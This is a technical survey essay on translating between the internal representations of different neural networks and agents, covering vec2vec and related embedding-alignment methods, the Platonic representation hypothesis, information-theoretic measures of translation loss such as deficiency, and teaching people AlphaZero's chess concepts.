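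The guarantee weakens gradually if training stops a little short of the minimum, but it rests on strong assumptions. The embedding must have exactly as many dimensions as the world has latents, and the theorem describes the best possible solution with unlimited data. The Gaussian assumption can't simply be relaxed either. Among worlds with independent latents, unchanging statistics and additive noise, Klindt and colleagues prove that only Gaussian latents give this guarantee. They also trained networks on images of a robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian distribution, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the network's states. When the angles came from a trained controller moving the arm, it never explained more than 50%. (The controller's movements broke several of the assumptions at once, so this doesn't isolate the effect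 of the Gaussian one.)

The theorem doesn't directly cover the models in *Social-JEPA*, which used an older training objective without the Gaussian condition. The theorem also requires each agent's observations to reveal all the latents. A car's rear camera doesn't show what is in front of the car, so the theorem would not explain the match between the front and rear cameras even if the models had been trained with the objective it assumes.

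### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

Klindt and colleagues measure success on the embeddings themselves. We often know only how well two networks predict, and in that case a near miss can matter a great deal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. Each model has an embedding $f(x)$ for every input and a vector $g(y)$ for every possible answer, and it predicts

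$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer, an invertible linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's, provided that the embeddings and the answer vectors spread out in every direction of the space. This diversity condition is easy to meet for GPT-2 because it has about 50,000 possible tokens and far fewer dimensions.

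But the models' predictions can get as close as we like without their embeddings becoming any more alike. In a small version of the construction, two networks classify photographs of the bus line as one of the four places. In each network, the embedding for a place is one unit from the origin, and the vector for the corresponding answer has length $s$ and points in the same direction.

| Place | Network A's embedding | Network B's embedding |
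|---|---|---|
| Depot | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bridge | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Market | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Corner | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

No linear map carries A's embeddings to B's, because the Depot and the Market are opposites in A but at right angles in B, and a linear map keeps opposites opposite. The networks' predictions differ only in which wrong answers they give the lowest probability. When $s$ is 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 0.18 bits. Raising $s$ to 10 leaves the embeddings unchanged, but both networks then give the right answer a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence falls to about 0.0007 bits.

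When Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, some that performed similarly well had substantially different representations, apparently for the same reason. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which may help explain why large networks often seem easy to align. The researchers also define a stricter distance, based on log-probabilities, and prove that models close by that measure must have similar representations. The difficulty resembles the noisy channel from the discussion of natural latents, where a small divergence also allowed very different latents.

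Anchors would reveal the mismatch between the two bus networks. Three anchors, at the Depot, the Bridge and the Corner, determine an affine map from A to B. This map sends A's Market to (−2, −1), but B's Market is at (0, 1). A lookup table would translate all four places perfectly, but it wouldn't help with a photograph taken between two of them.

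## Translating without matched examples

To get an anchor, somebody has to run the same input through both networks, which isn't always possible. For example, someone with a file of embeddings from an unknown model may be unable to run new sentences through that model. Several research groups have tried to find the map using two unmatched collections of states instead. This can work only if separately trained networks arrange their inputs in nearly the same shape and the two shapes fit together in only one way.

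### Matching by shape

Suppose two networks embed the same three images, and in each network the distances between the states are 3, 4 and 5. Even if the second network's states are shuffled, so that we don't know which image each one belongs to, we can still pair them up. In each network, only one state lies at distances 3 and 4 from the other two, so those states go together, and the same reasoning pairs the rest. If all three distances were equal, any of the six pairings would fit. If there were four states at the corners of a square, eight pairings would fit, for the same reason that the mirror map fits the corridor.

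Distances in real networks never agree exactly, so we look for the pairing that makes them agree best. One common method, Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, chooses weights $\Gamma_{ik}$, which give the strength of the pairing between state $i$ in the first network and state $k$ in the second, to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}.$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between states $i$ and $j$ in the first network, and $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between states $k$ and $l$ in the second. Finding the minimum is hard. Even 20 states allow about $2.4\times10^{18}$ one-to-one pairings, so programs search for a good pairing and may miss the best one.

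### Convergence and translation

The hope that different networks' representations will have matching shapes comes largely from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that different networks are coming to represent data in more similar ways, and that as vision and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which data points are near each other. It suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

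Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, propose a stronger version. They conjecture that if networks share a training objective and a kind of input, such as text, we can learn to translate between them without matched pairs, even when their training data and architectures differ.

Neither claim implies the other. Two networks could be very similar but hard to match because their shared shape is nearly symmetrical. A successful translation between two of today's networks doesn't show that networks become more alike as they grow.

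Much of the evidence for convergence relies on matched data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), for example, describes a way to find, for each word, the direction in a network's internal state that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, even between language and vision models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model, they changed which object the model reported there. This is good evidence that the rotation preserves something the models use. But the researchers fitted the rotation on a subset of matched words, so they did not test whether one can be found without matched examples.

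### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues call their method vec2vec. Each embedding model has its own input adapter, $A_1$ or $A_2$, a small network that maps the model's embeddings into a common space. A shared network $T$ processes them there, and output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ map the results back into each model's own space. To translate from the first model to the second, we apply $B_2\circ T\circ A_1$.

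Without matched pairs, we can't penalise a translation for differing from the right answer, so Jha and colleagues use several indirect penalties. The first is an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the discriminator misclassifies. The translator is also trained against discriminators in the common space, which learn to identify the model each embedding came from. This training pushes the distribution of translated embeddings towards that of genuine ones. But a translator could match the distributions and still map embeddings of sentences about cooking to embeddings of sentences about football, and the reverse.

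The cycle loss penalises any difference between an embedding and the result of translating it into the other space and back. A related loss does the same for an embedding mapped into the common space and directly back to its own. The cycle loss penalises a translator that gives different sentences the same embedding, but not one that swaps sentences about cooking with sentences about football, because translating back can reverse the swap.

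The last loss penalises changes in the dot products between pairs of embeddings, which measure how similar the embeddings are. Sentences about cooking lie close to sentences about restaurants, so their translations should too. This rules out the swap unless football happens to be related to everything else in the same way that cooking is. (The formula in the paper compares the dot products of two unrelated batches of texts, which would penalise even a perfect translator, so it is presumably a slip.)

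The method needs all of these parts. For one pair of models, vec2vec picked out the right text 91% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Jha and colleagues removed the cycle loss, the dot-product loss or the discriminators in the common space.

### How well it translates

For training, Jha and colleagues took two sets of a million passages, with no passage in common, from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They embedded one set with one model and the other set with the other model. To test a translation, they found the genuine embedding nearest to it, usually among 8,192 candidates, and checked whether it belonged to the same text.

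The main test of vec2vec used five text models. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on the same pretrained network, or backbone, called BERT, while GTR and Granite have other backbones. Copying an embedding unchanged from one BERT model to another already found the right text at least 99% of the time, probably because the models started from similar weights. Copying between models with different backbones found the right text about 0% of the time, so those pairs are the real test of translation. The table gives vec2vec's accuracy for those pairs and for translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images.

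| Test | Right text nearest |
|---|---|
| Different backbones, new passages from Natural Questions | 82–100% |
| Different backbones, tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Different backbones, medical records | 1–60% |
| From a text model to CLIP | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to a text model | 0–72% |

The first row is striking because the method never sees a matched pair. Translation also worked between GTE and Qwen, a model 37 times its size, with the correct match picked from 1,024 candidates 92% of the time in one direction and 88% in the other. The translations kept enough meaning to be a privacy risk. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues could recover information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails from the translated embeddings alone, as judged by GPT-4o.

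Vec2vec depends heavily on familiar text. When it was trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on medical records, it beat chance for every pair of models but sometimes did worse than no translation. Between E5 and GTE, copying the embedding unchanged found the right record 98% of the time, while vec2vec found it 60% of the time.

The training is also unreliable. For models with different backbones, only 3 of 15 random starting points reached 80% accuracy within a fixed amount of training. Jha and colleagues report the best of several attempts, but someone with no matched texts may be unable to tell which attempt is best. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text models. It averaged 0.41 on their measure, the fraction of candidates that lie closer to the translation than the right one does, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is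 guessing.

### Clusters as landmarks

A much simpler method does better. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) drops the adversarial training and looks for a linear map. Dar reasoned that two large samples of text will contain the same broad themes even if they share no sentences, so clusters of embeddings can be used in place of anchors.

His program sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and finds the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them. Each pairing may contain mistakes, so the program repeats this step 30 times with different clusters. It then describes every embedding by its similarity to the paired cluster centres, much as Moschella and colleagues did with real anchors. For each embedding from the first model, it averages the 50 embeddings from the second whose descriptions are most similar. It uses these averages as approximate matches to fit a rotation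 or reflection. It then applies this map, finds better matches, and fits the map again, up to 100 times.

Mini-vec2vec found the right text at least 96% of the time for all 20 combinations of source and target among the same five models. It used 60,000 texts instead of 2 million and ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics card. Dar had to increase the number of clusters to 30 for GTR and GTE, and even then the method occasionally produced a worse map, with an accuracy of about 90%.

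A nearly rigid map works so well here that these text models seem to differ mostly by a rotation or reflection. But the match isn't exact. After Dar subtracted each model's average embedding, the cosine similarity between a translation and its target averaged between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the pair. So a translation can be closer to the right text than to 8,191 others and still miss much of what the target state contains.

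### From pictures to captions

A harder test is to match a network trained only on images with one trained only on text. Schnaus and colleagues attempted this with 7 vision models and 3 language models. Their method, GeoWarP, also starts by pairing clusters, but uses a better search to find the pairs. It then alternates between matching individual images to captions and refitting a rigid map.

On a standard set of captioned photographs, GeoWarP scored 0.154 on average. Mini-vec2vec scored 0.223, and vec2vec was generally close to guessing. A score of 0.154 means that with 10,000 captions, about 1,540 wrong ones would lie closer to a translated image than the right one. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched images and captions, only 6 would. GeoWarP therefore finds the right region of the space but seldom the right caption. This was enough to sort small photographs into ten categories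 with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When the captions came from a different dataset than the photographs, GeoWarP's score worsened to 0.236.

Adding a few matched pairs helped a lot. For one pair of models, rival methods needed 100 to 500 matched pairs to equal GeoWarP's result with none, and one never equaled it. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's score was at least 14 times lower than the best rival's. This may be the most useful result in practice, because people who want to connect two networks can usually find 20 matched examples.

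Schnaus and colleagues also found that the method works best when the two spaces are most alike. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, a standard similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA) accounted for 69% of the variation in how well the translation worked. But computing CKA requires matched examples, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unmatched data whether two spaces are similar enough to align. They also point out that most text on the web doesn't describe visual scenes, so captions are a favourable case.

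### How similar the spaces really are

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the scores used to support the Platonic hypothesis can make larger networks look more alike by chance. If we compare 1,000 inputs in spaces with thousands of dimensions, CKA can be well above zero even when the embeddings are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer and a 32-layer network give 384 comparisons, and the highest of 384 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of a few.

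Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs of inputs many times and recording what the whole procedure then reports. They set the new zero at $\tau$, a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, if the raw score is 0.30 and $\tau$ is 0.25, the corrected score is only 0.07.

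They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. Another score takes an item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many the two lists share. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

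Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree closely. The original tests used only 1,024 images with captions. In such a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may share a nearest neighbour only because there are few other cars. In a collection of millions, the two models can make different but reasonable matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the average overlap between the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%.

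An overlap of 0.8% is still far above chance, and it stays stable if the number of neighbours grows along with the collection. Koepke and colleagues reply that truly shared representations would agree at every level of detail. They argue that the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is also coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 capture little more than an item's general category. They also found that the match with vision models no longer improves in newer and stronger language models.

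Pairs of models that take the same kind of input kept their agreement as the collection grew, which fits the translation results well. Text models share enough detail for mini-vec2vec to pick out single passages. Images and captions share only broad categories, which is about what GeoWarP recovers. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* found a similar pattern in people's judgments of materials. It used Gromov-Wasserstein alignment to compare visual judgments with verbal descriptions, and the two matched by category but not item by item.

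Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish everything the name "Platonic" suggests. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from observed convergence, but allows the more modest reading that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations. An alignment map requires only this modest reading, provided the agents' observations have a common source.

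### World models with different encoders

The networks so far represent single texts or images, but a world model also has to predict what happens next. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment makes world models more alike. They used four visual encoders, which turn camera images into embeddings. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers trained in different ways, and ResNet is an older convolutional design. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a predictor on its output, using the same predictor design for all four, in five simulated tasks such as navigating a maze or manipulating a rope.

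Li and colleagues measured how many nearest neighbours each predictor's internal states shared with those of a reference predictor based on DINOv2. During ten rounds of training, the predictors based on SigLIP and MAE became more like the reference on most tasks, but the one based on ResNet did not. Poor performance doesn't fully explain this, because the ResNet model reached its goal in the maze 76% of the time, slightly more often than the larger DINOv2 models, whose states stayed close to the reference. The researchers attribute the gap to the difference in architecture.

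Some of the similarity between the predictors seems to come from learning to predict, rather than being inherited from their encoders. Similarity usually fell when the predictors first transformed the encoders' output, then often rose again as training continued, without the predictors generally becoming more like their own encoders. But longer training didn't reliably increase similarity, which sometimes fell or levelled off.

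Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained networks to translate the states between them. In the maze, these hybrids reached the goal 72% to 90% of the time. On a second navigation task, they succeeded 42% to 64% of the time when the first half came from DINOv2 or SigLIP, but at most 2% of the time when it came from MAE. The researchers attribute this mainly to MAE's weaker planning on that task. But the complete MAE model still succeeded 56% of the time, so it seems that joining two competent models can fail even with a trained translator between them.

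All of this concerns the weaker hypothesis, that representations converge. The similarity scores relied on matched recordings, and Li and colleagues did not try to find a map without matched recordings.

### Colours without names

In human colour vision, we know the right pairing of colours, so we can test whether the pattern of similarities alone recovers it. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) compares judgments of how similar pairs of colours are. The alignment method receives a table of similarities from each group, without labels showing which colour is which.

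The method recovers the right pairing between groups of people with typical colour vision, but not between people with atypical colour vision and those with typical vision.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people with typical vision judge red and green to be 5 apart, red and blue 4, and green and blue 3. Colour-blind people judge red and green to be 1 apart, red and blue 4, and green and blue 5. If we pair each colour with itself, the squared differences between the two groups' distances add up to 16 + 0 + 4 = 20. If we swap red and blue and leave green paired with itself, they add up to 4. The method would therefore choose the swap, although both groups were looking at the same three colours.

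The failure shows that the two groups' similarity judgments are structured differently, as expected when one group's eyes distinguish colours that the other's do not. A translation can still exist, because both groups judged the same colours and anyone who knows the labels can pair their states directly. If a colour-blind person can't tell a particular red from a particular green, the map from typical states to theirs merges the two, and the map back can't recover which of the two it was, as with "far" and "near".

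It also shows that the matching can fail, so the successes between similar groups and similar networks are somewhat informative. But the method always returns a pairing, with no sign of when that pairing is wrong. In the invented example, the swapped colours get the best score, and detecting the mistake takes one labelled colour, either red or blue.

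## What is lost in translation, and how to measure it

We need to know what a translation is for before we can say how much it loses. A map into a colour-blind person's states may have to merge a red with a green. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how bright a flower is, but it matters a lot to someone sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### Processability and transformation loss

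Takahashi makes this dependence part of his theory of how people and AI systems with different world models could understand each other. The theory is a proposal without experiments, and he says its equations aren't a runnable algorithm.

In his definition, an alignment map depends on the receiver as well as the sender:

$$\tilde T=\Phi(T\mid\theta,\zeta).$$

Here $T$ is the sender's state, $\tilde T$ is its translation, $\theta$ describes what the receiver tends to notice, and $\zeta$ describes how the receiver forms representations. Because receivers differ in $\theta$ and $\zeta$, the same state may need different translations. For example, a machine-learning engineer may represent "long-term well-being" as measurable behaviour, while a clinical psychologist represents it as a relationship of trust and responsibility. To warn the engineer that a patient is losing trust, the psychologist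 may have to describe behaviour that the engineer can measure.

Takahashi wants translations to be "processable", meaning the receiver can rebuild the sender's state within their own world model and learn from it. Formally, either the translation causes the receiver a prediction error below some threshold, or the receiver is willing to explore the translation despite a larger error. This is a weaker goal than agreement, because people can follow each other's reasoning and still disagree. People can also agree on a word such as "justice" without understanding each other, because they connect it to different things.

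A processable translation can leave out almost everything. Takahashi takes the example of a price from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A shopper who sees that coffee has become more expensive doesn't learn whether a frost or a strike caused the increase, but knows enough to buy less.

To measure what a translation leaves out, Takahashi defines the transformation loss as

$$\Delta I=I(T;Y)-I(\tilde T;Y),$$

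where $Y$ is the sender's target, the thing that the sender is trying to estimate. The loss is the information about $Y$ that the sender's state carries minus the information that the translation carries.

Suppose a machine is hot or cold and wet or dry, with all four combinations equally likely. The sender tracks both facts, but the receiver tracks only temperature, so "hot and wet" translates to "hot". The sender's state and the translation both carry 1 bit about whether the machine is hot, so the loss for that target is 0. The sender's state also carries 1 bit about whether the machine is wet, but the translation carries none, so the loss for that target is 1 bit.

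The target could also be whether the machine is both hot and wet. This is true a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits, and the sender's state determines the answer. A receiver who hears "cold" knows the answer is no, but if she hears "hot", yes and no are equally likely. She hears "hot" half the time, so her average remaining uncertainty, which is the loss, is 0.5 bits. The same translation therefore loses 0, 1 or 0.5 bits, depending on the target.

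### Bad translations with good scores

A map that swaps "hot" and "cold" loses no information about heat, because anyone who knows about the swap can undo it. A receiver who doesn't know about it will be wrong every time. If she assigns 90% probability to the temperature she hears, the true temperature surprises her by $-\log_2 0.1$, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit if she had heard nothing.

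An even odder map sends "hot" when the machine is wet and "cold" when it is dry. It has no loss when the target is damp, although the receiver ends up with beliefs about temperature that are wrong half the time. Mutual information depends only on how well the sender's and receiver's states are correlated with the target, and ignores what the receiver takes her own states to mean. The observation test from earlier catches both maps, because the receiver will predict the wrong thing when she touches the machine. It makes sense to calculate the loss only for maps that have passed that test. (When rival maps fit the shared observations equally well, we need an anchor to choose between them.)

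Processability doesn't protect against bad translations either. A translator that reports "all normal" whatever the sender's state will rarely cause a prediction error in a receiver who expects the machine to be normal. The message is processable but carries no information, so everything the sender knew about the target is lost. Takahashi's main hypothesis about alignment maps is that translating an explanation into the receiver's terms will improve comprehension and reduce resistance. This translator could score well in an experiment that measured only resistance. He also suggests asking the original speaker whether the translation preserved their concern, which would be a better check.

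The loss can also be negative. Suppose the sender's damp gauge is right 90% of the time, so the sender's state carries 0.53 bits about damp. If the receiver has a perfect gauge of her own and her translated state includes its reading, that state carries 1 bit, and the loss is −0.47 bits. The loss would be the same if the translator discarded the message and the receiver relied entirely on her own gauge, so a negative loss doesn't show that the sender's message got through.

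### Why a translation can't add information

To measure the map itself, we have to leave the receiver's own observations out of $\tilde T$. The translation then depends only on $T$ and perhaps some random choices, and a result called the data-processing inequality guarantees that the loss is never negative. The proof works out the information that $T$ and $\tilde T$ together carry about $Y$ in two ways:

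$$I(T;Y)+I(\tilde T;Y\mid T)=I(\tilde T;Y)+I(T;Y\mid\tilde T).$$

A term such as $I(\tilde T;Y\mid T)$ is the information that $\tilde T$ adds about $Y$ once we know $T$. It is zero here, because the translation came from $T$ alone. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta I=I(T;Y\mid\tilde T)\ge 0.$$

The loss is the information about the target that the sender's state would still add after we have read the translation. The receiver can't recover it by thinking harder about the message. She needs a further observation or another look at the sender's state.

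Takahashi gives no method for estimating the loss in real agents. With neural networks, one could train one program to predict $Y$ from $T$ and another to predict it from $\tilde T$, then compare how well they do. Neither program is likely to use all the information in its input, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It can even be negative if the translation makes the information easier to use.

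### Comparing translations for every decision

The transformation loss also measures how much using the translation worsens forecasts of $Y$. Suppose we score a forecaster by log-loss, a penalty of $-\log_2 p$ when she gave the true answer a probability of $p$. With the best possible forecasts, someone who has only the translation has an average log-loss $\Delta I$ higher than someone who has the sender's state.

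The ranking of translations can change with the task. Suppose the target is heat and there are two translations. The first always names a temperature and is right 90% of the time. The second is never wrong but returns "unknown" 40% of the time. The second has the smaller loss, since it carries 0.6 bits and the first carries 0.53. But if the receiver has to guess the temperature, she will be right 90% of the time with the first translation and only 80% with the second, because she has to toss a coin when it returns "unknown".

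The cautious translation is better if she earns £100 for a correct repair, loses £2,000 for a wrong one, and can choose to do nothing. She acts only when that translation gives a temperature, and she earns £60 on average. Acting on the bold translation would lose her £110 on average, so she does nothing.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when we can produce the second source's signals by garbling the first's. Garbling means passing the signals through a fixed rule that may be random but doesn't depend on the target's true value. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) stresses that the same garbling has to work for every value of the target. If no such garbling exists, the second source is more useful for some decision, as *On Experiments* (2025) explains. Neither the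 bold nor the cautious translation is a garbling of the other, which is why each does better on one of the tasks.

Every translation made from the sender's state alone is a garbling of that state, so it can't be better than the original for any decision. If $\Delta I$ is zero, the translation is just as good as the original, as long as the receiver knows how to read it. When $\Delta I$ is positive, we can't tell from its size how much worse a particular decision will be.

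Lucien Le Cam, another statistician, introduced a measure of how far one source falls short of another, called the deficiency. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) describes it as how well someone who observes source $p$ can imitate someone who observes source $q$. With finitely many signals and target values, it is

$$\delta(p,q)=\min_M\max_y\ \tfrac12\sum_s\big|(Mp_y)(s)-q_y(s)\big|.$$

Here $p_y$ and $q_y$ are the probabilities of each source's signals when the target's true value is $y$, and $M$ is a garbling. For each garbling, we find the value of $y$ for which the imitation is worst, then choose the garbling whose worst case is least bad. A deficiency of 0 means the imitation is perfect.

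Deficiency isn't symmetric. The cautious translation has a deficiency of 0.10 relative to the bold one, because its best imitation is right 80% of the time instead of 90%. The bold translation has a deficiency of 0.06 relative to the cautious one. Its best imitation repeats the bold answer 60% of the time and otherwise says "unknown", and 10% of the answers it repeats are wrong.

By Le Cam's theorem, described in *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016), if the loss from a decision ranges from 0 to 1, someone with source $p$ can always keep their expected loss within $\delta(p,q)$ of what someone with $q$ achieves, whatever the truth is. For example, if the worst mistake costs £1,000 and the deficiency $\delta(p,q)$ is 1/4, using $p$ instead of $q$ need cost at most £250 more on average.

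The table compares the two measures for a receiver who tracks only heat. Deficiency here means the translation's deficiency relative to the sender's state.

| Target | Transformation loss (bits) | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0 | 0 |
| Damp | 1 | 1/2 |
| Whether the machine is hot and wet | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Damp, if the machine is wet 1% of the time | 0.08 | 1/2 |

The last row matters most in practice. When wet machines are rare, the transformation loss is small because the receiver can assume the machine is dry and usually be right. But if a wet machine can electrocute someone, a loss of 0.08 bits badly understates the problem. The deficiency stays at 1/2 because it measures the worst case, however rare. It is therefore the safer measure when a rare mistake would be serious, but it can overstate the problem for someone who makes many small decisions.

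*The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (2018) applies the idea to representations learned by neural networks, using a version of deficiency that equals the gap in the best achievable log-loss. But all of these measures assume that the receiver makes the best possible use of each signal, so the map that swaps "hot" and "cold" gets a perfect deficiency score too.

### Three causes of loss

A receiver may have no distinction that matches the sender's, as with the receiver who tracks only heat and the middle location in de Blanc's corridor. Improving the map will not help unless the new map gives the receiver's states new meanings.

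In other cases the receiver tracks the right distinction, but the map is too simple to compute it from the sender's state. Suppose the machine jams when it is either hot and wet or cold and dry, and the receiver tracks only whether it has jammed. The sender's embedding uses 1 for hot and −1 for cold, and 1 for wet and −1 for dry, so the machine has jammed when the two numbers are equal. The least-squares linear map gives 0 for all four states and so loses the whole bit, while a map that multiplies the two numbers preserves it.

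We can tell these two causes apart by trying a richer class of maps while keeping the meanings of the receiver's states fixed. Any loss that goes away was due to the map. If some loss remains even with the best possible map, the receiver is missing a distinction.

Loss can also build up over a chain of translations, even if each one is fairly good. Suppose five agents pass on in turn whether the machine is hot or cold, and each gets it right 90% of the time. The message carries 0.53 bits after the first agent, 0.32 after the second and only 0.08 after the fifth, when it is right 66% of the time. The transformation losses of the steps add up exactly to the total.

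Deficiencies obey the triangle inequality, as *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) notes, so the deficiency of a chain is at most the sum of its steps' deficiencies. For the five agents, this gives an upper limit of 0.5, and the actual deficiency is 0.34. The limit is useful when different people have tested the individual steps but nobody has tested the whole chain. A better translator at the end can't recover information lost earlier, by the data-processing inequality, so the remedy is to shorten the chain or go back to the original state.

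### Teaching the receiver a missing concept

Takahashi proposes that an AI translator should show people what it has left out. A program that summarises documents, for instance, would list the kinds of content it omitted. The list would help a receiver who understands its categories, but it would do little for someone who lacks one of the concepts, such as damp, and first has to learn it.

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, the chess program. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that regression can recover many human chess concepts from its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in it that people lack.

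In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games produced activity that spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The human games had slightly more varied positions, so variety on the board doesn't explain the difference.

AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, guided by its network. The researchers compared the network's activity along AlphaZero's preferred continuation with its activity along worse ones. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activity that favours the preferred continuation at every step, and looked for directions that involve few neurons. To find ideas AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of it chose different moves.

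This gave them many candidate concepts, which they filtered in two ways. They first tested whether each concept was teachable, using as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions that called for the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

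The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried puzzles that called for these concepts, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how many puzzles each solved, counting AlphaZero's move as the right answer.

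| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour matters because AlphaZero's line includes a queen sacrifice a few moves later, which leaves White better if the pawn has moved but lost if it hasn't. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

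The results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the roughly seven times implied by the reported figures. This is still reasonable evidence of improvement, but far less decisive.

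It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The AI students had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters did not. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the teaching may have simply prompted the grandmasters to look for more counterintuitive moves. They think the prompting affects such experienced players less, because they look for unusual ideas anyway. A second group of grandmasters, taught with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, would have helped settle the question.

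We can't infer from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed a demanding filter, and the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity. The filter tested concepts on a student that was an earlier AlphaZero with the same architecture as the teacher, and a concept that is easy for that student may be hard for a person, or the reverse.

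Even where the teaching worked, we know only that the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, and they say it isn't immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. So a grandmaster may have learned the concept that AlphaZero uses, or a different idea that leads to the same moves in these puzzles.

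## Maps flexible enough to match anything

Researchers can change a neural network's internal states directly, whereas they can't look inside a grandmaster to see which idea produced a move. To test whether a simple algorithm describes how the network works, they change one variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network. If the two changes always have the same effect on the output, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is the commuting test again, applied to deliberate changes.

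### Swapping one variable at a time

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "and". We can treat it as the controller of a warning light that should come on only when a machine is both hot and wet. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the machine is hot and 0 if it is cold, and $x_2$ is 1 if it is wet and 0 if it is dry. The network computes two internal numbers,

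$$H_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad H_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,$$

and turns the light on if their sum is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for a hot, wet machine and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

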